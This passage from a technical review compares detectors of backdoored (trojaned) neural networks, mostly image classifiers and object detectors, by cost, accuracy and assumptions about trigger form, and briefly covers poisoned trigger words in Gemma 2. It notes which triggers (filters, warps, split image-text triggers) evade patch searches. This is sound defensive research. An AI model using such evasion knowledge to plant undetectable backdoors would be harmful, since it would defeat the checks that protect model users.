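In the August 2022 object-detection round, entrants had 10 minutes to scan each model. Cheng and colleagues adapted older scanners to object detectors and timed them on seven combinations of dataset and architecture. Neural Cleanse averaged 50.6 hours per model and PixelBackdoor 49.7, both about 300 times the limit. Neural Cleanse took 2.2 hours on one kind of detector for aerial photographs, but 167 hours on a larger kind trained on everyday scenes.

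ODSCAN averaged about seven minutes, and in the February 2023 round, which it won, it took 431 seconds per model. ABS, also adapted to object detectors, took 0.14 hours, or about eight minutes, so ODSCAN's speed was less exceptional than the comparison with Neural Cleanse makes it look. Reese and colleagues list ABS among the scanners that needed 50 hours, which contradicts these measurements. Searching only a few candidates is enough to make a scan fast, but choosing the right ones is harder. ABS classified only 61% of the models correctly, compared with 95% for ODSCAN.

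### The cost of tuning

These times also leave out the time spent choosing a detector's settings. Shen and colleagues tuned K-Arm on 40 models already labelled clean or backdoored. They tried five values of β, ten rates of random picks, three values for each of the two screening thresholds, and five cutoffs for the final trigger size. If they varied one setting at a time and each scan took 278 seconds, testing the 21 values other than the cutoffs on all 40 models would have taken about 65 hours on one graphics card. That is a modest amount of computing for a developer, but a defender with an unfamiliar kind of model may need to repeat the tuning and may not have 40 labelled models for it.

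Feature-based detectors need tuning as well. TrojAI's evaluators retrained two high-scoring detectors with 128 values of each setting, leaving the other settings at their recommended values. They ran every version on 119 models, for a total of 15,232 verdicts per setting, and counted a verdict as wrong if the score fell on the wrong side of 0.5. Both detectors pass their features to a gradient-boosted classifier, a set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

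The error rate of the detector from the International Computer Science Institute depended on which setting the evaluators varied. It was 1% when they varied the minimum number of examples at the end of a branch, 10% for the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the others, and 21% for the number of features each tree could consider. The other detector, from a team that included Purdue, had an error rate between 7% and 9%, which was highest when they varied the learning rate.

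A defender who uses someone else's feature-based detector on a new kind of model could therefore lose much of its accuracy by choosing one setting badly. The study is weaker evidence about trigger searches, because neither of these detectors seems to depend on one. A comparable study of ODSCAN would need 15,232 scans for every setting, which would take about 76 days on one graphics card. This is probably why developers tune searches on a few dozen models and why we know less about how sensitive searches are to their settings.

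### What a cheap scan leaves out

Weight analysis takes a few seconds per model, far less than any trigger search, but someone has to train the reference models first. In the TrojAI rounds where researchers tested linear weight classification, the organisers supplied 120 to 288 labelled models, so entrants didn't have to train them. A company that wants to check an unusual architecture may have to train its own reference models, half of them with trojans.

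As with MNTD, weight analysis takes less total time than trigger search only after the defender has scanned enough models. That number is about R × T / s, where R is the number of reference models, T is the time to train each one and s is the time for one trigger search. This ignores the few seconds that each weight analysis scan takes. The table uses 50 reference models, roughly the number that linear weight classification needs for each architecture.

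| Training time per reference model | Break-even against a 431-second search | Break-even against a 50-hour search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 70 models | 1 model |
| 1 hour | 418 models | 1 model |
| 10 hours | 4,178 models | 10 models |

Faster searches have therefore weakened the argument that weight analysis saves compute. On an object detector, replacing Neural Cleanse with weight analysis could save enough compute on the first scan to make up for training 50 reference models. If it replaces ODSCAN instead, that may take hundreds or thousands of scans, and the defender has to train new reference models for each new architecture.

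Small models are an exception. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.95 for clothing classifiers with only 20 reference models, when the method sorted the weights. These classifiers train quickly, so the whole reference set takes little compute. Large models take longer to train and usually require more references. Many defenders could share a public reference set instead of each training their own, provided that their models resembled those in the set.

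### When the cost decides

Scan time matters most to someone screening a large library. For a public repository of 10,000 object detectors, weight analysis would take 14 hours on one machine, at five seconds per model. On one graphics card, ODSCAN would take 50 days and the adapted version of Neural Cleanse would take 58 years. With 25 cards, ODSCAN would take two days. After the initial screening, one card could run ODSCAN on about 200 new uploads a day. A repository can therefore run an efficient search but not an exhaustive one. Weight analysis makes sense if the models share a few architectures for which reference models already exist.

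For a single model in a critical use, such as recognising road signs in a car, cost is rarely a good reason to skip the scan. Even the 999,000 one-minute searches in the first table could be finished in a week on 100 graphics cards, because the searches are independent. At an assumed two dollars per card per hour, this would cost about $33,000.

A longer, exhaustive search isn't necessarily more accurate, though. On the five-label models of the first TrojAI round, Neural Cleanse searched every label and classified 72% correctly. K-Arm classified 90% correctly in less than half the time. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to false alarms, since a search that continues on clean labels eventually finds small patterns for some of them too.

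A defender with time to spare would probably do better to relax the screening thresholds and repeat an efficient search from several random starting points. In Liu and colleagues' test with the yellow rectangle, Neural Cleanse settled on the wrong pattern 40% of the time. If the runs are independent, three runs would all settle on a wrong pattern about 6% of the time and would take three times as much computation as one.

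## What if the trigger is not of the assumed form?

A trigger search can find only triggers that its parameters can represent. Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern that covers the same small part of every image. An attacker can choose another kind of trigger, such as a colour filter, a slight warp of the whole image, a combination of ordinary objects (a bicycle beside a red car, say) or a pattern that changes with each image. The objection is that a detector that looks for small patches may find none in such a model and pass it as clean.

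Neural Cleanse blends a pattern p into an image x through a mask m, using the formula (1 − m) · x + m · p. Suppose the trigger is a filter that darkens every photograph by 30%. A mask of 0.3 everywhere and a black pattern would reproduce it exactly, but on a 32-by-32 image the mask's size would be 0.3 × 1,024, or about 307, compared with 16 for the white square on the German road signs. The size penalty pushes the search away from such a large mask, and the outlier test wouldn't flag the mask even if the search found it.

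The formula can't reproduce some triggers, however large the mask. A filter that multiplies every colour value by 1.3 would need 1 − m to exceed 1. A warp moves the contents of each pixel a short distance, so the change at any pixel depends on the pixels around it, and no fixed pattern can copy that. If the trigger varies with the image, there may be no single pattern that works on every image.

The search can still detect a trojan whose trigger is not of the assumed form, because it only has to find some pattern that activates the trojan. A classifier trained to respond to a warp, for example, may also respond to a patch.

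### Patch searches on filters and warps

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, measured how often this happens. (The first author is not the Wang of Neural Cleanse.) For each of three kinds of trigger, they trained 20 trojaned and 20 clean classifiers on the animal-and-vehicle dataset. The table gives the number of trojaned models each method caught and its number of false alarms.

| Method | Patch (of 20) | Colour filter (of 20) | Warp (of 20) | False alarms (of 20 clean) |
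| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

Neural Cleanse classified 95% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch, 52.5% when it was a filter and 67.5% when it was a warp. Calling every model clean would score 50%. K-Arm had a perfect score on patches but detected none of the models with filter triggers, so a better search for patches doesn't solve the problem.

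The problem is mainly in the search, since changing the threshold wouldn't turn the reconstructed patterns into working triggers. On one trojaned architecture, the patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed worked on 92% of images when the real trigger was a patch, but on only 64% to 74% when it was a filter and 62% when it was a warp.

### FeatureRE: constrain the features instead of the pixels

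The same Rutgers group had already proposed one answer in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). They observed that triggers that look different in every image can still have a similar effect inside the network. Their detector, FeatureRE, therefore looks for a regularity in the network's internal features, meaning the activations at its last convolutional layer.

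Suppose that layer had three neurons, and that three road signs with the trigger produced the activations (9.0, 0.2, 3.1), (9.1, 4.0, 0.5) and (8.9, 1.7, 2.2). The second and third numbers vary with the sign, but the first is always about 9. In a three-dimensional plot, the triggered images would lie close to a plane. With thousands of neurons, they would lie close to a hyperplane, the set of points where certain neurons have fixed values and the rest can vary. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of six kinds of trojan and found that most triggered images lay near such a hyperplane, while clean images did not.

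FeatureRE searches for two things at once. One is a function F that alters an image, represented by a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a changed one. F can therefore tint an image, warp it or add a different pattern each time. The other is a mask m over the features. Let a be the features of a clean image, t the average features of the altered images and B the remaining layers of the classifier. The search minimises the cross-entropy penalty for the target label on

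B((1 − m) · a + m · t).

FeatureRE replaces the masked features of a clean image with those from a version altered by a function F, and checks whether the classifier outputs the target label. To rule out trivial answers, F must not change the image much, the masked features must be nearly the same for every altered image, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a trojan if this replacement produces the target label more than 80% of the time.

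Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% across their main tests. On the animal-and-vehicle dataset, with 20 trojaned and 20 clean models for each trigger, the accuracies were as follows.

| Trigger | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| Warp | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| Different pattern for each image | 55% | 58% | 95% |

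FeatureRE also caught nine of ten trojans that shift every label to the next one. An outlier test on mask sizes would work poorly on these because every label is a target. In a separate test, MNTD caught 16 of 20 warping trojans with four false alarms, while FeatureRE caught 18 with none. So a feature-based detector can avoid specifying a trigger form and still be no more accurate on unusual triggers.

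Searching for a wider range of triggers takes more computation. FeatureRE needed about nine minutes per model on the ten-label dataset and two and a half hours on a 200-label version of ImageNet, even with K-Arm's scheduling. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it had fewer than ten clean images per label.

FeatureRE still assumes a lot about the trigger. It limits the change to the image to a mean squared difference of 0.15, measured after dividing each colour value by the dataset's standard deviation. For the animal-and-vehicle images, that allows F to shift every colour value by about 8% of its range, or about 25 of the 1,024 pixels by half the range. A strong filter would exceed the limit, although a weaker version might still activate the trojan. FeatureRE also assumes the hyperplane, and an attacker who knows this can train the model to violate that assumption.

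### UNICORN: learn where the trigger is simple

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to a transformed image. The altered image is

φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t),

where φ converts the image into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image alone, this is the ordinary blending formula.

A trigger that affects the whole image can be small in the right representation. A faint wave added to a photograph changes every pixel, but if φ lists how strongly each spatial frequency occurs in the image, the wave changes only a few numbers, and a small mask can cover them. The defender doesn't know which representation suits the attacker's trigger, so UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks, together with the mask and the pattern.

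Neural networks can represent almost any transformation, including ones that turn a clean classifier's input into a convincing picture of another class. UNICORN therefore limits the search in four ways:

- converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image
- the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation
- the altered image must score above 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the original, on which identical images score 1
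- the features most affected by the trigger must produce the target label even when the remaining features come from a different clean image

The method depends heavily on the fourth limit, which resembles FeatureRE's hyperplane. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers on one architecture fell from 94% to about 65%.

UNICORN's main result is that its reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6% on trojaned models, across eight attacks, nine architectures and two datasets. This figure doesn't measure detection, because a search could produce equally successful patterns on clean models. A smaller experiment tested detection on 40 models per trigger type, and UNICORN correctly classified 95% of them for patches, 97.5% for filters and 92.5% for warps.

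That experiment used a single architecture and flagged a model if any label's reconstructed trigger worked more than 90% of the time. In the larger set of results, five of the 88 combinations of attack, architecture and dataset had a success rate below 90%, so the same rule would have missed those trojans. Detection accuracy might therefore be somewhat lower on other architectures.

### BTI-DBF: isolate the benign features first

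FeatureRE and UNICORN both search directly for the trojan's features, repeating the search for each possible target label. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach. Its method, BTI-DBF, starts with the few correctly labelled clean images that the defender has.

It first looks for a mask over the features such that the classifier is right when it uses only the masked features and wrong when it uses only the rest. If L is the cross-entropy penalty for the correct label, the search minimises

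L(using features · m) − L(using features · (1 − m)).

The mask marks the benign features, and the rest may belong to a trojan. BTI-DBF then trains a neural network to alter images so that the benign features stay the same and the others change as much as possible, within a limit on the visible change. The defender doesn't have to guess the target label, and the network can change each image differently.

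Xu and colleagues designed BTI-DBF to repair models, not to classify them as clean or trojaned. They train the suspect model on the altered images with the correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the change. A clean classifier would also yield a mask and an altering network, because some features always contribute less than others to correct answers. Using BTI-DBF as a detector therefore requires adding a rule for telling clean models from trojaned ones.

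The paper argues that the earlier methods reconstruct the wrong thing. It plots image features for a trojan whose trigger varies with the image. The features of images altered by FeatureRE and UNICORN lie far from those of images with the real trigger. The plot is suggestive but not conclusive, because it uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and doesn't reliably preserve distances.

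### DISTIL: search among plausible images

The methods so far widen the search and then add limits. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) narrows it from the start, though without requiring the trigger to be small. *DISTIL* argues that a search over raw pixels tends to end in adversarial noise, which fools clean and trojaned classifiers alike. It searches instead through a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing random noise in steps. The model was pretrained on about 64 million images, so it tends to produce patterns with some visual structure.

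DISTIL runs once for each pair of source and target labels. At each of 50 steps, it nudges the emerging picture in the direction that raises

log [f(target | picture) / f(source | picture)],

where f gives the suspect classifier's probabilities. It also adds a little random noise at every step, since fragile adversarial patterns rarely survive noise. If the classifier assigns the finished picture to the target label with high confidence, the picture becomes a candidate trigger. Otherwise DISTIL tries again, up to five times.

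To score a candidate, DISTIL adds it to clean photographs of the source class and averages the probability of the target label minus that of the source label. If stop signs with the candidate on them average 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", the score is 0.85. The model's score is the highest over all pairs of source and target classes. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free, but only the search is; scoring needs clean photographs, as Neural Cleanse does.

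DISTIL's reported detection accuracy averages 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark with trojans from many published attacks, and 81.4% on six image-classification rounds from TrojAI. It correctly classified 63.7% of TrojAI object detectors, compared with 54.3% for the next best method in the comparison. The comparison leaves out ODSCAN, which did far better on object detectors in its developers' own tests.

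The TrojAI figures warrant some caution. The *DISTIL* supplement labels the same numbers as AUROC, which is a different measure. DISTIL's developers also chose its settings using labelled TrojAI models, and with fixed settings the average fell from about 81% to 76%. The full search took up to 14.4 hours per model in the round with the most labels, while a faster version that tries one source class per target took 12 minutes. In Mirzaei and colleagues' own results, the faster version scored two to six percentage points lower in every round, although they state that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

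DISTIL's triggers are also more restricted than those of FeatureRE or BTI-DBF in one respect, because DISTIL adds the same picture to every photograph, and no fixed picture can reproduce a warp. DISTIL still classified 84% of models correctly in the tests with warp trojans on the animal-and-vehicle dataset, presumably because some fixed pictures also activate those trojans.

### Triggers split between image and text

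If a model takes more than one kind of input, an attacker can split the trigger between them. For example, a trojan in a visual question-answering model can be made to activate only when the photograph contains a certain patch and the written question contains a certain word. Searching for the patch or the word alone will probably fail, because neither has any effect without the other.

TIJO, a method developed at SRI International, searches for both parts of the trigger together. It searches for the visual part in the features an object detector extracts from the photograph, because the question-answering model receives those features rather than the pixels. On a benchmark of such models, TIJO achieved an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.6 for searches limited to one kind of input. This improvement depends on knowing that the trigger may have two parts and which inputs they occupy, so TIJO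 still assumes a form for the trigger, although one that suits these models better.

### The same methods in another team's tests

Developers tend to test their detectors on triggers of the form the detectors assume. The *DISTIL* comparison partly addresses this, since Mirzaei and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. The table lists the detectors' accuracies on the animal-and-vehicle dataset alongside those from the UNICORN paper.

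| Method | Patch: UNICORN paper | Patch: DISTIL paper | Warp: UNICORN paper | Warp: DISTIL paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 76% | 68% | 64% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 76% | 73% | 56% |
| UNICORN | 95% | 83% | 93% | 65% |
| BTI-DBF | – | 84% | – | 87% |
| DISTIL | – | 95% | – | 84% |

UNICORN's lead over Neural Cleanse on warps shrank from 25 percentage points to less than two. Neural Cleanse lost 19 points on patches, the triggers it was designed to find, so these test models, which covered several architectures instead of one, were probably harder in general. UNICORN kept an advantage on some other triggers, such as patterns that vary with the image, where it scored 73% and Neural Cleanse 58%. Averaged over all eleven attacks, UNICORN scored 71% and Neural Cleanse 62%.

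BTI-DBF did better, averaging 82%, and it beat DISTIL on warps. That fits its design, since its altering network can change each image differently, as a warp does. But it averaged only 68% on the six TrojAI rounds.

A narrow search can still do very well when the attacker uses the type of trigger it covers. Those six rounds mostly used patches, with some colour filters from the third round on. UNICORN had lower accuracy than Neural Cleanse in all six. K-Arm, which searches only for patches, averaged 80% across them and beat DISTIL in three.

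TRODO, another detector in the comparison, looks for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger. It takes images unlike the training data and tests how easily small changes make the classifier treat them as familiar. It averaged 81% on the animal-and-vehicle models and 79% on the TrojAI rounds, well above UNICORN on both. The objection about trigger form therefore has some force as an argument for other kinds of detector, although DISTIL's averages were higher still.

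Repairing a model is another way to test a reconstructed trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues trained trojaned models to ignore the reconstructed triggers and then measured how often the original trigger still worked. One of the attacks reduces the number of colour levels in the image. That attack still succeeded 98% of the time after repair with triggers from Neural Cleanse, 81% with those from UNICORN, 12% with those from BTI-DBF and 9% with those from DISTIL. In the UNICORN paper, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger for the same kind of attack had worked on 99% of images, so a reconstruction that works on nearly every image may still miss the trigger the attacker planted.

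The developers of DISTIL had an interest in the outcome of these comparisons and may have tuned the other methods less carefully. Some of the results are also oddly similar across datasets. UNICORN's accuracies on the animal-and-vehicle models and the road-sign models differ by at most half a percentage point for each of eleven attacks, and a dozen accuracies for other methods are identical on the two datasets. Independent tests on about 200 models each would normally differ by several points by chance. The table is therefore weak evidence for the exact size of any gap. These tests did not include FeatureRE.

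### Why a wider search doesn't settle it

Each reply widens the assumed form of the trigger but keeps some limit on it.

| Method | What the search can change | What limits the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | a fixed pattern and mask in the pixels | small mask |
| FeatureRE | anything a neural network can do to the image | small visible change, few features, nearly constant features |
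| UNICORN | a pattern and mask in a learned representation | small mask, visual similarity, separable features |
| BTI-DBF | anything a neural network can do to the image | small visible change, benign features stay the same |
| DISTIL | one picture added to every photograph | pictures the diffusion model can produce |

Also, none of the attacks that Wang, Mei, Mirzaei and their colleagues list in their tests uses a combination of ordinary objects as the trigger. Such a trigger might change a large part of the photograph and use features that the classifier needs for normal classification. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF would probably all have difficulty reconstructing it, since they limit the visible change and rely on the trojan's features being separate from the benign ones.

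Removing the limits would make the search useless. Let S be the set of changes that a search can express, and v(S, f) the highest success rate that any of them achieves on classifier f. If a larger set S′ contains everything in S, then

v(S, f) ≤ v(S′, f)

for every classifier, whether clean or trojaned. If S′ contains every possible change, including pictures that cover the whole photograph, v(S′, f) is close to 100% for any competent classifier. Widening the search helps detection only if the trojaned models gain more than the clean ones do.

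The developers' own experiments show signs of this trade-off. When Wang and colleagues raised FeatureRE's limit on the visible change from 0.05 to 0.35, it caught 20 of 20 trojaned models instead of 18, but false alarms rose from none to three of 20. Loosening either of the other two limits also produced more false alarms. The numbers are small but consistent. FeatureRE already includes a separate step, borrowed from another method, to tell planted trojans from adversarial patterns that work on clean models.

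A search that is too wide can also find the wrong pattern in a trojaned model. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the features produced by UNICORN's reconstructed trigger matched those produced by the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. Doubling the permitted mask from 10% to 20% of the representation lowered the match from 0.88 to 0.80 for patches, from 0.72 to 0.59 for filters and from 0.80 to 0.65 for warps. Shrinking the mask to 1% lowered it even more, so the best limit lay in between. A defender can't measure the match without knowing the real trigger.

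DISTIL provides the clearest evidence that restricting a search can help. Mirzaei and colleagues ran it with and without the diffusion model, giving both versions clean images and the same added noise. Searching the pixels directly averaged 66% accuracy on the TrojAI rounds, while searching through the diffusion model averaged 84%. The benefit was largest in the later rounds, which had more complicated triggers.

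A defender could instead run separate searches for patches, filters and warps, but the false alarms would add up. If each search wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and the errors are independent, at least one of the three will flag about 14% of clean models. To keep the total at 5%, the defender would have to limit each search to about 1.7%, which requires stricter thresholds and means missing more trojans. Setting those thresholds would also take several hundred clean models, far more than the 20 that Wang and colleagues used for each trigger in the UNICORN tests.

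## Why does the search find triggers in clean models?

Some of the patterns that a search finds in clean models are *natural trojans*, which work much like planted triggers even though nobody attacked the model. The search is working correctly when it finds one, because it looks for a small change that sends many images to one label, and a natural trojan is such a change.

Training leaves these patterns behind because it rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the right label. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Grass in a photograph may then make the model more likely to answer "cow", whatever animal is shown. These patterns also arise when two classes look alike. Road signs for speed limits of 30 and 80 differ only in the first digit, so a small patch that makes a 3 look like an 8 could cause the model to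 misread every "30" sign.

Researchers who study adversarial examples call these patterns universal adversarial patches or perturbations. *TOP* describes a model poisoned with a common fixed trigger as having a universal adversarial perturbation built into it. Natural and planted trojans therefore differ in how the model acquired the weakness.

Natural trojans seem to be common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural counterparts to 20 types of planted trojan in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315, an average of about 5.6 per model.

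### How TrojAI looked for them

To find clean models that detectors misclassified, TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best entry in a round and checked which clean models it classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5. A clean model became a candidate for closer study if no more than half of the teams classified it correctly.

In nine of the first twelve rounds, candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The other three rounds had only one or two candidates each. Round 2 was one of these, although Purdue's researchers considered natural triggers common in that round and a major cause of false alarms. The evaluators excluded entries with a high cross-entropy, so their count may leave out the detectors that natural triggers misled most.

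The evaluators then compared the candidates' training settings with those of random groups of clean models. In round 4, the only difference that stood out was that the candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on deliberately altered inputs with their correct labels. This is puzzling because Purdue's researchers found natural triggers mainly in models trained without it. Both findings could be true if strong adversarial training misled the detectors for a reason other than natural triggers. Reese and colleagues did not establish that any candidate contained a natural trojan.

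A second study searched directly for natural triggers in the road-sign classifiers of round 11. The evaluators optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the background. After they excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, success rates were similar for clean and trojaned models. Large background patches nearly always worked, apparently because the classifier treated them as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which matched the form of the planted triggers, were less reliable. Reese and colleagues put the limit on their success rate at 80%, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the image explains only some of the errors.

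Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans do not appear to have distorted the programme's scores, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was a candidate, so there were few widespread false alarms that natural patches could have caused.

A third study looked for shortcuts in a classifier of satellite photographs. The evaluators tested whether its error rate for one kind of site changed with something irrelevant, such as the time of day. They measured the change by

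z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ photographs, and p\* is the error rate in both groups combined. For military facilities, photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rest with a z of −14.3, when anything beyond about 2 in either direction is usually considered significant. But z grows with the number of photographs, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean a large change in error rate. The evaluators also reported the most extreme of many time windows, and left it to future work to test whether such shortcuts cause false alarms.

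Reese and colleagues define natural trojans in language models as harmful behaviours that arise from patterns in untampered training data, but their experiments don't search for any. They measure how much weight a model's attention mechanism gives to planted trigger words. In tests on Gemma 2 with five prompts per trigger, each trigger received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in a clean model or one poisoned with another word. The results therefore don't show how common natural trojans are.

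### When most models are clean

False alarms from natural trojans matter most when few models are trojaned, because they can then outnumber real alarms. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 1% of them trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. The detector would then raise 90 real alarms and 990 false ones.

| | Trojaned | Clean | Total |
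| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Passed | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, or 8.3%. If π is the proportion of trojaned models, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of clean models it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of clean models, while catching 90% of trojaned ones, for half of its alarms at the repository to be correct.

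A second check can help, but it needs different evidence. If natural trojans caused the 990 false alarms, repeating the search would probably find many of them again. Pasting the reconstructed patches onto new photographs wouldn't help much either, because natural triggers work on those too. A check that dismissed 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real ones would leave 72 trojaned models and 99 clean ones. Then 42% of the remaining alarms would be right, but 28 trojaned models would pass instead of 10.

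### Ex-Ray: compare the trigger with the classes

In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues present Ex-Ray, which checks whether a reconstructed trigger uses the same features that normally distinguish the original class from the target class. They reason that a planted trigger changes the label through features that don't belong to the target class. A natural trigger tends to imitate the target class or hide what marks the original one. The reconstructed patterns often look like noise in both cases, so Ex-Ray compares neurons instead of pixels.

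Suppose a search has found a patch that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first identifies the neurons that separate the two classes. It runs a sign of each kind through the network up to a chosen layer, exchanges the activations of some neurons between the two, and runs the rest of the network on the results. It looks for the smallest exchange that swaps the labels. Let g be the layers before the exchange, h the layers after it, v a stop sign and t a speed-limit sign. The mask M must satisfy

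h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(t)) = "speed limit"

h(M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(t)) = "stop",

with the sum of M as small as possible. An entry of 1 exchanges a neuron's activation completely, 0 leaves it alone and values in between mix the two. Ex-Ray optimises one mask over many pairs of images, and about ten clean images per class are enough.

It then repeats the procedure with plain stop signs and the same stop signs carrying the patch. This second mask identifies the neurons that the patch relies on. If M₁ is the mask for the two classes and M₂ the mask for the patch, Ex-Ray considers the trigger natural when

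sum of min(M₁, M₂) > β × the smaller of the two masks' sums,

where β is 0.8 by default. The table shows a layer with five neurons and two possible patches.

| Neuron | M₁ (classes) | M₂ for patch A | M₂ for patch B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Overlap with M₁ | – | 1.8 | 0.1 |

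The overlap must exceed 0.8 × 1.8, or 1.44. Patch A works entirely through neurons that already separate stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it is natural. Patch B works through other neurons, so Ex-Ray treats it as planted. A model passes only if all its reconstructed triggers are natural.

Two natural masks can differ by chance because the search is random and uses few images. Ex-Ray therefore also swaps the two masks. If the swapped masks still produce the intended labels on more than 80% of the images, it classifies the trigger as natural despite the difference.

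Ex-Ray has to exchange features in both directions because a patch can change a stop sign's label either by adding features of a speed-limit sign or by suppressing those of a stop sign. If it only copied features from speed-limit signs to stop signs, it might miss the features that mark a stop sign and mistake a natural patch that hides the word "stop" for a planted trigger.

### What Ex-Ray gained and lost

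Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17–41 percentage points, of Neural Cleanse by 25 and of a scanner from SRI by 2–15. The largest gains partly reflect low starting accuracy. Liu and colleagues let ABS accept fairly large triggers so that it would miss few trojans, which also produced many false alarms. On round 4 models with patch triggers, Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS from 44% to 86%; calling every model clean would have scored 78%. On round 2 models, it raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse from 48% to 73%, compared with 67% for calling every model clean.

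The results on TrojAI's withheld test models are better evidence, because the evaluators ran those tests themselves. The table gives the AUROC.

| TrojAI round | ABS alone | ABS with Ex-Ray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Ex-Ray also discards some real trojans. Across the tests on TrojAI's training models, it removed 78–100% of the false alarms but increased missed trojans by up to 30%. On round 2 models with patch triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. With Ex-Ray, it caught 198 and wrongly flagged 19. At those rates, ABS alone would raise about 4,000 alarms in the repository of 10,000 models, and 2% of them would be correct. Adding Ex-Ray would reduce this to about 410 alarms, of which 17% would be correct, but it would leave 28 of the 100 trojaned models undetected.

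The Ex-Ray check is fairly quick, adding an average of 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds for ABS. Simpler ways of comparing neurons also remove many false alarms, though. The best one that Liu and colleagues tried reached 85% accuracy on the same round 2 models, compared with 88% for Ex-Ray.

Ex-Ray doesn't require a trigger to be small, so it can also find trojans that a size limit would exclude. Liu and colleagues tested it on triggers made of ordinary content. In one case, a face classifier labels George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush when Barbara Bush is also in the picture. Across five datasets, ABS classified 58–70% of the models correctly on its own, even with the best possible size limit, and 83–88% with Ex-Ray. The search only has to find a pattern whose features don't belong to the target, so it can succeed without reconstructing Barbara Bush's face.

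### TOP: does a pattern for one image work on others?

*TOP*, short for transferability of perturbation, measures how many images a pattern works on, not where the pattern came from. The detector computes a small change that alters the model's prediction for one image, then adds that change to other images. In a clean model, the change usually depends on details of the original image and has little effect on others. In a trojaned model, it often activates the trojan, so it alters the predictions for other images too.

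If d(j) is the change computed for image j, and there are n images, the *fool rate* is the share of the n² combinations in which f(x(i) + d(j)) differs from f(x(i)). The *fool concentration* is the largest share of the n² combinations that switches to any single label. Ten images give 100 combinations. If 60 of them change the prediction, 45 of them to "speed limit", the fool rate is 0.60 and the fool concentration is 0.45. The fool concentration is usually more informative, because a trojan tends to send images to one target label.

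On small clothing classifiers, the fool rate was 0.08 for clean models and between 0.30 and 0.81 for trojaned ones. This held even for a trigger that inverts three pixels around their average values, which no fixed pattern can reproduce. The results were less clear on TrojAI models, where the AUROC was 0.87 in round 1, 0.85 in round 2 and 0.83 in round 3. When the detector was trained on one round and tested on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

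TOP is less suited than Ex-Ray to separating natural trojans from planted ones, because a natural trigger that works on many images would raise both of TOP's measures in a clean model. The scores can show that a model is unusually easy to fool with one pattern, but they don't identify the cause.

### Tampering or safety?

Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. TrojAI's evaluators treated a model as trojaned only if they had poisoned it themselves. By that rule, reporting a working natural trigger is a mistake, and Ex-Ray improves the detector by discarding the trigger. Reese and colleagues defend this rule for image models and prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that someone intended the fault. They also argue that planted triggers are so much more reliable than natural ones that they are effectively a different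 class of attack.

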